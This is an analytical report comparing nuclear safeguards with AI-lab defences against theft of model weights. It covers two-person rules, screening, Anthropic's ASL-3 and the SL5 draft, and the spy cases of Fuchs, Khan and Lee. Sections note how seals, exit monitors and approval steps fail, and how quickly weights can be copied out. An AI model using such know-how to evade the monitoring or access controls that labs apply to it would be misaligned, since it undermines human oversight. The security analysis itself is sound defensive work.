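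How hard inspectors press may depend more on their trust in the operator than on the amount missing. The 69 kg of plutonium at Tokai became public only because a campaign group disclosed it. In 2011 the IAEA reported a discrepancy of 19.8 kg of natural uranium, containing less than 150 grams of uranium-235, at a laboratory in Iran, and it was still pursuing the unresolved part in 2013. Iran, unlike Japan, had given inspectors good reasons for suspicion, but trust in a government is a poor guide to whether one of its employees is stealing.

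Published totals can also change. In 1977 two US agencies released figures for missing nuclear material that differed from those they had given Congress earlier. GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978) found that the Department of Energy had removed items that did not belong in the category and separated low-enriched from highly enriched uranium. Both corrections may have been proper, but GAO thought they cast doubt on the reliability of the data.

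The American rules try to limit the manager's discretion over alarms. A plant may close an alarm only if it finds a clerical error that "clearly was the cause", identifies some other specific cause, or substantiates that no material is missing. If it cannot do so within an agreed time, it must normally telephone the NRC within 24 hours. When the estimated sudden loss exceeds five formula kilograms, the plant must report the alarm within 24 hours and stop the affected work until it has finished investigating, unless stopping would make the cause harder to find. Continuous processes may run for one more day while staff check the arithmetic. A plant must report an actual loss or theft within one hour of discovering it, according to the NRC's *Description of Requirements Under 10 CFR Part 74*.

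An AI company that monitors its network will face the same temptation, because large transfers out of a data centre usually have harmless causes, such as backups, new customers or faulty software. Companies could adopt the American rule almost unchanged by keeping each alarm open until somebody has identified the specific transfer that set it off, and by having someone who isn't responsible for the system's uptime decide when to close it.

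## Two-person rules and staff screening in nuclear plants and AI labs

The two-person rule is meant to stop a theft of nuclear material or model weights while it is happening, whereas material accounting can reveal a theft only afterward.

### What the rule requires

Under a two-person rule, two qualified people must be present whenever anyone is with the protected material or working on it. Each must know the work well enough to recognise a wrong act, and neither should be able to complete the task alone. Where possible, a plant uses equipment to prevent one person from completing it, for example by fitting a vault with two locks and giving the keys to different people.

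The two-person rule lapses if the second person leaves, as colleagues did at Luch when they took cigarette breaks while Leonid Smirnov filled his vials. It also fails if the second person stays but can't recognize a problem. Bunn and Sagan (2018), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, describe a 2015 prison escape in New York in which a guard took inmates hamburger meat with tools hidden inside by another employee. The guard could have stopped the delivery, but he didn't know about the tools. A clerk who watches a technician weigh plutonium and signs for the result without understanding the scales is in much the same position.

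### Seals, exit detectors and separate books

A plant can't keep two people beside every container day and night, so it adds other measures. It seals containers with tags, wires or fibre-optic loops that a thief has to break or remove to get inside. If a seal is intact, staff usually assume that the contents haven't been disturbed. Radiation monitors at the exits screen people for nuclear material as they leave. The plant also gives custody of the material and control of the records to different employees, so that someone who steals material can't also alter the records to hide the loss. Under a reliability programme, the plant checks employees' backgrounds before giving them access, watches their behaviour afterwards and asks colleagues to report anything worrying.

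Seals and exit monitors can fail. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal in common use, in which testers defeated every one without leaving signs that a normal inspection would reveal. Defeating a seal took about five minutes on average, using materials from a hardware shop. In another test, a manufacturer gave a security expert a radioactive sample that it was confident its exit monitor would detect. He carried the sample through undetected in three of five tries.

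Five tries are too few to establish a detection rate, but even a poor monitor could be effective against someone who steals a little at a time. Suppose it catches one removal in ten. A thief who makes 25 trips, about as many as Smirnov made, has a 7% chance of never being caught (0.9^25).

That calculation assumes that each trip carries an independent risk of being caught, but an insider may know how to avoid that risk. Bunn visited a Russian institute in the mid-2000s where people leaving the uranium vault passed through an American monitor and then a less sensitive Russian one. On Thursdays, radiation from a medical isotope plant next door set off the American monitor, so staff switched it off, and every employee knew it was off that day.

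### The arithmetic of pairs

Calculations about the two-person rule depend on independence in the same way. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is corrupt, and that an employee who wants to enter the vault gets a partner chosen at random. If corrupt employees are scattered independently through the staff, the chance that both members of the pair are corrupt is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

Now suppose that a corrupt employee can win over an honest partner one time in ten, through friendship, money or threats. The chance of failure becomes

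1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000

This is a hundred times worse than the first figure, though still ten times better than trusting one person. (If either member of the pair might start the plot, the chance doubles to about 1 in 5,000.)

Better screening also helps less than the first calculation implies. If a plant cuts the share of corrupt employees tenfold, to one in 10,000, the chance that both people in a pair are independently corrupt falls a hundredfold. But the chance that one is corrupt and recruits the other falls only tenfold, because the remaining thieves are just as persuasive.

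A two-person rule is weaker if the thief can choose the partner. With 100 colleagues to choose from, the chance that at least one is already corrupt is about 9.5%. If the two can find each other, the rule fails about once in 10,000 times without anyone having to persuade an honest employee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, quotes advice from the US standards agency NIST to consider rotating these duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation makes it harder for a thief to wait for an accomplice's shift.

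A two-person rule relies heavily on honest employees reporting a thief who asks for their help, because if they only refuse, he can ask someone else. Suppose each colleague he approaches has a 10% chance of agreeing, a 50% chance of reporting him and a 40% chance of refusing without reporting him. If he keeps asking, he has about a one in six chance of finding an accomplice before anyone reports him. If the chance of being reported drops to 10% and the chance of agreement stays the same, he succeeds half the time. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good figures for nuclear workers.

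Insiders sometimes work together. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes. In a Sandia study of major heists, they were more common than lone insiders, perhaps because well-guarded targets require more help. Neither figure gives the chance that a particular pair of employees will fail, but both are hard to reconcile with the idea that corrupt employees end up together only by chance. Nuclear security experts seem to underrate the danger. In a survey covering most of the countries that hold highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, most experts rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to a group of insiders.

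### How pairs fail together

The Northern Bank robbers came to the two managers' homes dressed as policemen and defeated a two-person rule by holding both families hostage. Prosecutors alleged that one manager was a willing accomplice, but the court acquitted him. Whether the gang recruited one keyholder and coerced the other or coerced both, the rule failed because the same gang put pressure on both people in one operation, so their individual honesty hardly mattered. Bunn and Sagan also cite a review of major crimes which found that this kind of coercion frequently works.

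A bank or a plant can make such an attack harder by not revealing far in advance which two people will be on duty. It could also give employees a discreet way to signal that they are acting under threat.

Two of Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards, who did not need to be coerced, assassinated the Indian prime minister in October 1984. That June she had ordered an attack on Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple at Amritsar. After death threats, officials sent extra security staff to her residence, mainly to stop an attack from outside. Some officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because it would damage her claim to be secular. One of the killers was a long-serving guard and her personal favourite, and the other was a newcomer.

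Removing every Sikh guard would have been unfair to the loyal ones, and religion is a poor test of who will turn violent. The more useful lesson for a two-person rule is that one event can change several people's loyalties at once. In an AI company, a bitter dispute over how to use a powerful model could do the same to colleagues who share views, even though each had passed the same checks.

### Why more guards can mean less security

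Guards accounted for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites, so a guard is also another person with access who could steal. Estimating how likely an individual guard was to steal would require knowing how many guards the sites employed. A senior Russian nuclear security manager quoted by Bunn and Sagan called guards "the most dangerous internal adversaries".

Sagan argued in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that more nuclear security forces may produce less security. Adding people reduces the risk of insider theft if a thief needs the consent of all of them, but increases it if any one of them can provide access alone. If one employee in 1,000 is corrupt, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one corrupt guard, and a site with 100 guards has about a 9.5% chance. The larger force therefore poses a greater insider threat when each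 guard can reach the material alone, even if it is better at keeping outsiders out.

Extra people can also make everyone less careful. Before Major Nidal Hasan shot dead 13 people at the Fort Hood army base in Texas in 2009, two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that he had exchanged emails with a foreign terrorist. Each wrongly thought the other was monitoring his messages. Hasan's superiors at his previous post also had little reason to act, since he would soon be transferred.

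In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, and set off several alarms. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months. The protesters reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons and hammered on its wall. The armed guards inside heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work. Each layer of security gave the people behind it reason to think someone else would have dealt with a real intruder.

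### Screening and missed warnings

Background checks are a weak defence against employees who change after they are hired. Ilyass Boughalab passed a security review in 2009 and had access to a vital area at Doel, a nuclear power station in Belgium. In late 2012 he left to fight for terrorists in Syria. Bunn and Sagan say he was radicalised after the review, and that it took only months. They also cite a German analysis of people who went to fight in Syria, which found that 13% had shown no signs of radicalisation until they arrived there. Even repeated checks can miss someone who is already a traitor, as when Aldrich Ames, a spy inside the CIA, passed lie detector tests.

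Reliability programmes are meant to detect such changes, but colleagues often don't report what they see. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, carrying supplies and doing maintenance. He called non-Muslim co-workers infidels and warned fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report colleagues' suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of the union members did. Mobley was later arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, though there is no sign that he stole or damaged anything at the plants.

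A study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems found that 97% had worried supervisors or co-workers beforehand, and that their organisations had ignored the signs. Detection is harder than this figure suggests, because the researchers started with known saboteurs. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are corrupt, and 5% of the honest ones do something in a year that worries a colleague. Even if both corrupt employees are also reported, the security team receives about 100 reports about honest people and only two about corrupt ones. The team can talk to everyone reported, but treating them all as thieves would make people reluctant to report.

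The same study found that 92% of the sabotage followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a dispute or a demotion. Bunn and Sagan therefore recommend handling complaints fairly and dealing with bullying managers, which is inexpensive and helps even if nobody was planning a crime. They admit that nobody knows how much discontent contributes to the theft of nuclear material. Smirnov's complaint was about prices, which his managers could not have done much about.

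Employees also break rules that get in their way. Guards in Russia and the United States have patrolled with unloaded guns or turned off intrusion detectors that gave too many false alarms. One security specialist estimates that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful, though that figure sounds like a guess. A two-person rule is an obvious one for staff to quietly ignore, since it takes up two people's time and almost never prevents anything.

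### What a second person still costs the thief

These failures are a reason to distrust the one-in-a-million figure, but they don't show that one person is as safe as two. A lone thief can keep his plan to himself, as most of the Russian insiders caught in the early 1990s did. A properly enforced two-person rule would have forced each of them to deceive, avoid or recruit a colleague. Recruitment is risky, as at Sevmorput, where the men who stole naval fuel were caught after one thief's brother asked a co-worker to help find a buyer.

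The rule also makes coercion harder. A gang that needs two keyholders has to identify both, hold both families hostage and keep both households quiet until the job is done. The Northern Bank robbers managed it, but a gang with fewer people might not have. Bunn and Sagan recommend making an insider overcome as many difficult and different obstacles as possible and, where practical, designing security to withstand a small group of insiders. The second person is therefore more useful if they see the work differently from the first. An accountant and a technician from separate departments are probably less likely to share a grievance, have the same manager or take breaks together.

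### Two-party authorisation at Anthropic

Anthropic announced a version of the two-person rule in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It applied the protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model was that capable. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and is different from SL3 on RAND's scale.

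According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access expires automatically after a limited period. In plans published in October 2024, the company said this procedure would remove standing access to the weights, meaning access that an employee can use at any time without asking.

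A hacker who steals one employee's password would now also need the physical key and a colleague's approval. The security team also has fewer periods of legitimate access to watch. But the arrangement is weaker than a nuclear two-person rule, because the second person approves the access but may not watch what the first person does with it. An approver can spot a strange request, but a dishonest engineer can wait until he has a real reason to work on the weights.

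How well Anthropic's two-person rule works depends largely on details the company has not published, such as who may approve a request and how often they refuse. If any of a hundred colleagues can approve, a thief can choose the friendliest or the busiest. An approver who sees dozens of routine requests a week may stop checking them carefully, much as the guards at Y-12 grew used to false alarms.

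An insider might also alter the software that handles the weights instead of asking for them. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, and cryptographic signatures that identify who made each change. It uses Claude to help review routine changes. A reviewer has an advantage over a colleague watching from the next desk because he can take as long as he needs to understand the change.

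### The insiders left out of ASL-3

ASL-3 is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, defined in a footnote as employees who have no access to the systems that process weights and can't request it. It doesn't cover "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access or can request temporary access, or any insider working for a state.

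The label "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to a person's access, not their skill. An engineer who has never broken a rule before counts as sophisticated if her job involves the weights. Smirnov had no accomplice and no buyer, but he would have fallen in the excluded group because he handled the uranium every working day. A sales manager who tried to break into the systems would be covered.

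Anthropic made the change on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, and describes it as a minor revision on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so the standard covered an ordinary engineer who decided to steal the weights for money.

Critics objected that the exclusion also weakened protection against outsiders. Criminal hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own employees may not be able to stop a hacker using an employee's account. Two-party authorisation partly answers this objection because it is designed for this case. The objection still has force if approvals are routine, or if the hacker waits until the employee's request is approved and then uses the open session.

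A second dispute, later in 2025, concerned the cloud companies that run Claude in their data centres. One critic argued that senior people at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order their staff to extract the weights, and that Anthropic's policy committed it to protecting against corporate spies. Anthropic employees replied that the May update had excluded this threat, and that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed models. One of them said that the main worry about models at this level was individual terrorists or small groups, and that theft by a cloud partner would add little to that danger. The same employee had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and could not find out why the footnote used a broader phrase. If the company's own staff read the definition differently, it is hard to tell how many people the standard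 excludes.

Anthropic's reasoning is defensible for the danger that ASL-3 addresses, because a terrorist group is unlikely to have a member among the few engineers who work with the weights. But the reasoning does not cover an engineer who wants to sell the weights, since he might sell them to anybody. The insiders whom the standard leaves out are still subject to controls. Two-party authorisation most directly controls the people who request access to the weights. When Anthropic announced ASL-3, it also said it would continue to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders, though it has not promised that those defences are good enough.

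### What Anthropic's policy says now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced the previous version in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For the same models, it recommends that the industry take precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights, a term that hardly describes a theft an engineer has planned for months.

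The policy is much stricter about insiders with access to AI systems that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. It recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" could not use them to cause a catastrophe. It adds that this will probably require controls or monitoring that apply to everyone up to the chief executive. This goes further than the old standard, but it is a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations alone, because a careful company might fall behind careless ones. The three revisions to the policy that Anthropic had listed by the end of May 2026 dealt with other matters.

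Anthropic plans to watch insiders more closely. In the October edition of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027. AI models would search these records for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or other AI systems. PNNL makes a similar case for using AI at nuclear sites, because human staff can't examine large amounts of data around the clock or easily notice faint patterns across several systems. Anthropic describes its roadmap targets as public goals rather than hard commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, Zvi calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises people had relied on.

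Monitoring has to be quick, because a thief with a fast connection could copy a large model in under half an hour. It also has to cover the people who run it. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence officer who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets from the US National Security Agency, was a systems administrator whose tasks included looking for security weaknesses. He arranged a transfer to a site in Hawaii that had not yet installed software for detecting unusual activity.

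### People and buildings in the SL5 draft

The closest match to the nuclear rule is in a March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which describes what a company would need to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale. The assumed attacker is a state operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to.

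The company would keep its most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single building. Every machine or terminal connected to protected information would stand in a "Red Zone", a sealed area built to the standards US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secrets. Red Zones would have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes required them. People would have to identify themselves to enter through a pair of interlocking doors, which would stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

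Two authorised people would have to be present in a Red Zone at all times. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels could enter without an escort. Two people would also have to authorise sensitive operations on the weights or on the encryption keys that protect them, and at least one would have to be a custodian with that top clearance. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this with cryptography, for example by splitting a secret so that each person knows only part of it.

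| Nuclear two-person rule | Anthropic's two-party authorisation (2025) | SL5 draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Both people present throughout | Second person approves the request; no stated duty to watch the work | Two authorised people in every Red Zone |
| Each able to recognise a wrong act | Approver sees the stated reason for access | A top-level custodian takes part; others test and sign code before it runs |
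| Neither able to finish alone | Neither can start alone; access then expires after a set time | Split secrets or approval by several people |

Having a second person present protects less against theft in a data centre than in a plutonium workshop. A colleague can see someone put a can of plutonium in a bag, but a command that copies weights to a thief's machine may look much like one that makes a backup. The draft addresses this by banning interactive programming inside the enclaves. Instead of typing commands there, employees would have to submit finished code for testing and approval, which gives the second person time to understand what the first wants to do. This would also slow research, so the draft allows freer experimentation on the rest of the isolated network.

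Screening becomes stricter at each clearance level. Everyone would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. Staff at the third level would report foreign contacts, those at the fourth would also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth would accept restrictions after leaving the company. At the top two levels, investigators would interview employees and their referees. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Smirnov's theft lasted about five months from the first vial to his arrest, so an annual check could easily have missed it. The draft therefore adds continuous monitoring, which would be most intensive for the custodians.

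Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help. They also ask whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring, and how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard. The company's own chief security officer would certify its buildings, but Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance that would give. Health-care providers and defence contractors have often been wrong when vouching for their own security, which suggests it would give little.

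### Who has agreed to follow such rules

The SL5 draft does not bind any company. Its acknowledgements list the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind as contributors, but state that they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the project behind the draft, says that current best practice at the leading AI companies falls short of SL5, and that on the present course AI systems will probably be automating AI research before any company reaches SL5. According to MATS, an AI safety research programme, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with some of these companies.

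Google DeepMind's plan, as Nevo described it in 2025, went only as far as SL2, which does not cover insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the actual security of the leading companies at about SL3, which covers disgruntled employees. If that is right, the companies may be somewhat more secure than they have promised to be. But a company could have every measure on RAND's SL3 list and still not know whether it would catch an engineer with approved access who tried to take the weights. To find out, it would have to ask a trusted employee to try, without telling anyone else on the security team.

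## Stolen nuclear secrets and the problem of free copies

Nuclear accounting relies on the conservation of matter. If an employee carries 50 grams of plutonium out of a plant, the plant has 50 grams less. Russian inspectors could therefore return to Sukhumi after five years and still discover a loss by checking the store against an old inventory. But an engineer who copies model weights takes a complete copy and leaves the original intact, so even a perfect inventory check would find nothing missing, whether the next morning or five years later.

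### Why better measurement doesn't help

A plutonium plant can detect smaller losses by buying better instruments. When somebody copies a file, nothing is missing, however much the thief has gained, so the chance that a test for losses raises an alarm is no higher than its false-alarm rate. Computers can check a stored file exactly, so that rate is zero and the test would never raise an alarm over a copy.

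An inventory can still reveal a theft in two cases. If a thief takes a physical drive, the drive will be missing, just as the fuel rods were after sailors at Andreeva Guba took them. An inventory can also detect an unauthorised copy that is still on the company's machines. If the records list 40 copies and a search finds 41, somebody has to explain the extra one. But once the thief has moved that copy out and deleted it from the network, a search will find only 40.

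The remaining evidence comes from the copying itself, when a machine reads the files and sends them somewhere. If nobody records this at the time, no later inspection can reconstruct it. Nuclear programmes have had the same difficulty with secrets, since a spy who copies a bomb design leaves the original in the filing cabinet.

### Klaus Fuchs and the plutonium bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, offered his services to Soviet intelligence in 1942 while working on the British bomb project. He joined the Manhattan Project the next year, and after the war he ran the theoretical physics department at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. In his signed confession, in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said that at first he passed on mainly his own work. At Los Alamos he gave away the principle of the plutonium bomb's design, which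 he considered the worst thing he had done. He spied for about seven years, last handing over information in February or March 1949.

Harwell's security officer became worried about Fuchs in late 1946, and MI5, the British security service, watched him for several months from January 1947. *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) reports that MI5 found nothing because Fuchs had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. If he had been stealing plutonium, it would still have been missing after he stopped meeting them.

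Fuchs was caught only because codebreakers deciphered his handlers' wartime messages in the late 1940s, according to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*. The messages referred to the spy by a code name, and MI5 narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and his friend Rudolf Peierls, another physicist from Germany. One cable mentioned a numbered report, MSN-12, which Fuchs had written. Another placed the spy in Chicago in late 1944, when Fuchs was there and Peierls was still at Los Alamos. The government couldn't use the cables in court without revealing that it could read Soviet codes, so the prosecution relied on Fuchs's confession of January 1950, and he was sentenced to 14 years in prison.

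Historians and physicists still disagree about how much Fuchs helped. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after he met his courier in Santa Fe. The Soviet physicist Flerov, interviewed in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), thought the spies had saved one or two years at most, because Soviet workers still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium. History Today cites an estimate of six months to two years. Flerov had a professional interest in giving a low figure, but even if the spies saved two years, the Soviets still had to do most of the work after the theft.

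### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in May 1972 at FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory. FDO did research for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Khan was cleared only for low-level Dutch information. Albright writes in *Peddling Peril* that Khan's colleagues, who liked him and relied on his knowledge of materials, ignored the limit. In late 1974 Khan was given German centrifuge documents to translate. Laufer (2005) reports in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days.

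Khan also took home packets of classified drawings. When FDO needed some reports translated into English, he offered his wife's services, and the company agreed although she had no clearance. Albright concludes that Khan obtained detailed designs of two Dutch centrifuges and the German G2. He also learned about a more advanced Dutch machine, the M4 or 4M.

Pakistan's attempts to buy parts exposed Khan. In August 1975 a Pakistani diplomat in Belgium asked an American-owned company about a device that controlled the speed of centrifuge motors. The company was suspicious because the device had been developed specially for Urenco. That autumn a French supplier received an order from Pakistan, and officials linked it to Khan because its details came from a specific report by Urenco's Dutch partner. Officials then overheard him asking odd questions at a trade fair in Basel. FDO moved him to less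 sensitive work, and on 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers.

A colleague, FDO's technical photographer Frits Veerman, may have raised the alarm earlier. He said that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo on how the state had treated him, accepts that he telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously that year and called again when nothing seemed to happen. It could not establish whether he named Khan. He gave the company a detailed account only in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left. FDO dismissed Veerman in 1978, and the Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that the dismissal was connected to his reports.

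Dutch officials who suspected Khan chose not to arrest him. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Ruud Lubbers, who had been economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him. Albright gives a less flattering explanation, that Lubbers saw Khan mainly as a commercial threat to Urenco and the security service found no clear evidence of spying.

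The Dutch government never proved what Khan had taken. Its 1980 report, quoted in Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately kept secret data or passed it to a foreign power. The report did consider it plausible that Pakistan had gained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned two years later because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not try again, partly because they could not obtain any of the documents he had taken to Pakistan.

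The public report also left out the 4M. A Dutch radio programme obtained the secret version, and VPRO Argos' *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005) describes its annexes. One lists the reports that Khan or his wife translated, and another shows that some of his assignments concerned the 4M. FDO's security inspector drew up the list of translations for the inquiry, so the company could work out some of what Khan had seen, but it apparently did so only years after he left.

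### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Wen Ho Lee worked at Los Alamos on computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. In 1993 and 1994 he moved classified files from the laboratory's secure system to its open network and copied them onto portable tapes. He made another tape in 1997. The ten tapes held about 800 megabytes, including the codes themselves and data needed to run them.

The FBI discovered the copying in March 1999 during a separate investigation into whether China had obtained the design of the W88, an American missile warhead. Lee was the main suspect, and agents found the files when they searched his office and computer around the time the laboratory fired him. Monitoring software at Los Alamos had reportedly flagged his transfers as unusual years before, but nobody followed up. The FBI had also held back from searching his work computer because it thought it needed a warrant, although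 he had signed a form consenting to monitoring.

Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 offences, none of them espionage, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. A senior Los Alamos official testified that the files could change the global strategic balance. A veteran weapons designer later told the court that nearly all the information was already public. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him. Seven of the tapes have never been found. Lee said he had thrown them away, and the FBI dug through a landfill looking for them.

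### How information thefts come to light

Nobody in these cases noticed that a document was missing. Fuchs was exposed by his handlers' messages, Khan by his customers' purchases, and Lee by a search in an unrelated investigation. A company might be less likely to discover that its weights had been stolen, because a thief who runs the model on his own machines doesn't need to order unusual parts.

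Watching for strange behaviour inside the organisation helps only some of the time. In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams compared ten espionage cases with seven insider cases at nuclear and radiological sites. In seven of the espionage cases, the spies got their information through their normal duties. In the other three, they tried to widen their access, which drew attention from colleagues and investigators. Camp and Williams chose the cases for their range of lessons, so seven in ten isn't a reliable rate, but it suggests that an alarm for unusual access would miss many spies.

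When nothing is missing, investigators also have fewer clues about where to look. A shortage at a plutonium plant can be traced to one workshop and one month, but a leaked design could have come from anyone who knew it. MI5 intercepted Peierls's post and tapped his telephone, and it kept some of Fuchs's other colleagues under surveillance for years after Fuchs's arrest. In Lee's case, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos said ethnicity had been a major reason for singling him out. Good records of who had opened which files would have helped protect the secrets and also shielded innocent people from suspicion.

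### Weights and fissile material compared

The most important difference between weights and fissile material is that weights can be copied. Several other differences also affect what a defender can do, and some of them favour the AI company.

| Property | Plutonium or HEU | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stock after a theft | Smaller by the amount stolen | Unchanged |
| Signal at the exit | Radiation, which shielding can weaken | None; the drive looks like any other |
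| Recovery | Police can seize the material and weigh it | Seizing one copy does not rule out others |
| Resale | The seller gives up what he sells | The seller keeps a complete copy |
| Time from theft to use | Days to months of processing, plus building a bomb | Hours, if suitable computers are ready |
| Counting the stock | Uncertain for powder and solutions | Exact for registered copies |
| Size | Enough for a bomb fits in a bag | Terabytes, which are slow to send through a narrow connection |
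| Equipment needed | Metalworking and explosives workshops | Many specialised chips |
| Ageing | Usable for decades | Newer models overtake it |

The police undid Smirnov's theft by taking the uranium out of his bag. Finding all seven tapes would not have let the FBI undo Lee's copying, because it could not have shown that nobody had duplicated them first.

Khan's later career shows how stolen secrets can be resold. Pakistan built its first two kinds of centrifuge from the Dutch and German designs. Khan's network then supplied centrifuges or parts to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea, while Pakistan kept its own technology. Libya also received a bomb design, reportedly of Chinese origin, that Pakistan had itself acquired. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper 2007) describes Henk Slebos, a Dutch supplier and friend of Khan's, who had a suitcase of drawings of centrifuge parts. When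 Slebos's former employer warned security staff at Urenco's Dutch partner, they asked why he didn't go to Pakistan with Slebos and grab the suitcase. Somebody who bought stolen weights could pass them on far more easily, because no manufacturing is needed.

### Time to respond

Governments had years to respond to the theft of nuclear designs, but they used the time poorly. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, more than two years after Khan fled, and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. In January 1980 a British member of Parliament asked why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain, their partner in Urenco, about the breach (Hansard, 1980). The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, but Laufer writes that it imposed no meaningful sanctions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan a valuable ally.

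An AI company would have much less time than a nuclear plant to detect a theft. American rules give a plant three working days to detect the sudden loss of the material most easily used in a bomb. A thief with a fast connection and computers ready to run the model could copy two terabytes of weights in half an hour and spend the rest of those three days using them.

A company that learns of the theft late can still do something useful, such as warning software maintainers if the model is good at finding software flaws. But it can't get the model back, so an alarm during the transfer is far more useful than one the next day.

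The need for hardware slows some thieves. A two-terabyte model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it, and the leading chips hold very roughly 100 to 200 gigabytes each, so a thief needs ten to twenty of them, or a few if he compresses the weights. A lone employee like Smirnov probably doesn't own such hardware, though he might rent it. A rival company or a state could easily get it.

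The ageing of a stolen model protects the defender less than it first seems to. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that being overtaken matters if the worry is which country has the best models, though even then a theft might put the thief years ahead of where he would otherwise have been. It matters little if the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, because a better model elsewhere does not make the stolen one less dangerous. Old centrifuge technology was similarly valuable to a buyer who had none. In 1997, Libya began buying centrifuges based on designs from the early 1970s, and it reportedly paid Khan's network over $100 million in all.

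### Is part of a model worth stealing?

The IAEA's significant quantity works because fissile material from different sources can be combined. A thief who takes 4 kg of plutonium from each of two plants has 8 kg. Model weights cannot be combined this way, since half of one model and half of an unrelated one do not make a working model.

Half of a single model may not work either. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each using the output of the one before, so a thief with only the first half cannot finish the calculation. AI Frontiers notes that researchers have extracted parts of one of OpenAI's models by sending it queries, but a part is of little use to someone who wants to run the whole model.

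However, a thief doesn't need every byte. Engineers routinely store weights less precisely to save memory, and cutting each one from two bytes to half a byte often does little harm to the model's performance. Researchers have also removed a sizeable share of the layers from openly published models and recovered much of the lost performance with some further training. If a company built its model by adjusting a published one, the thief may need to steal only the adjustments.

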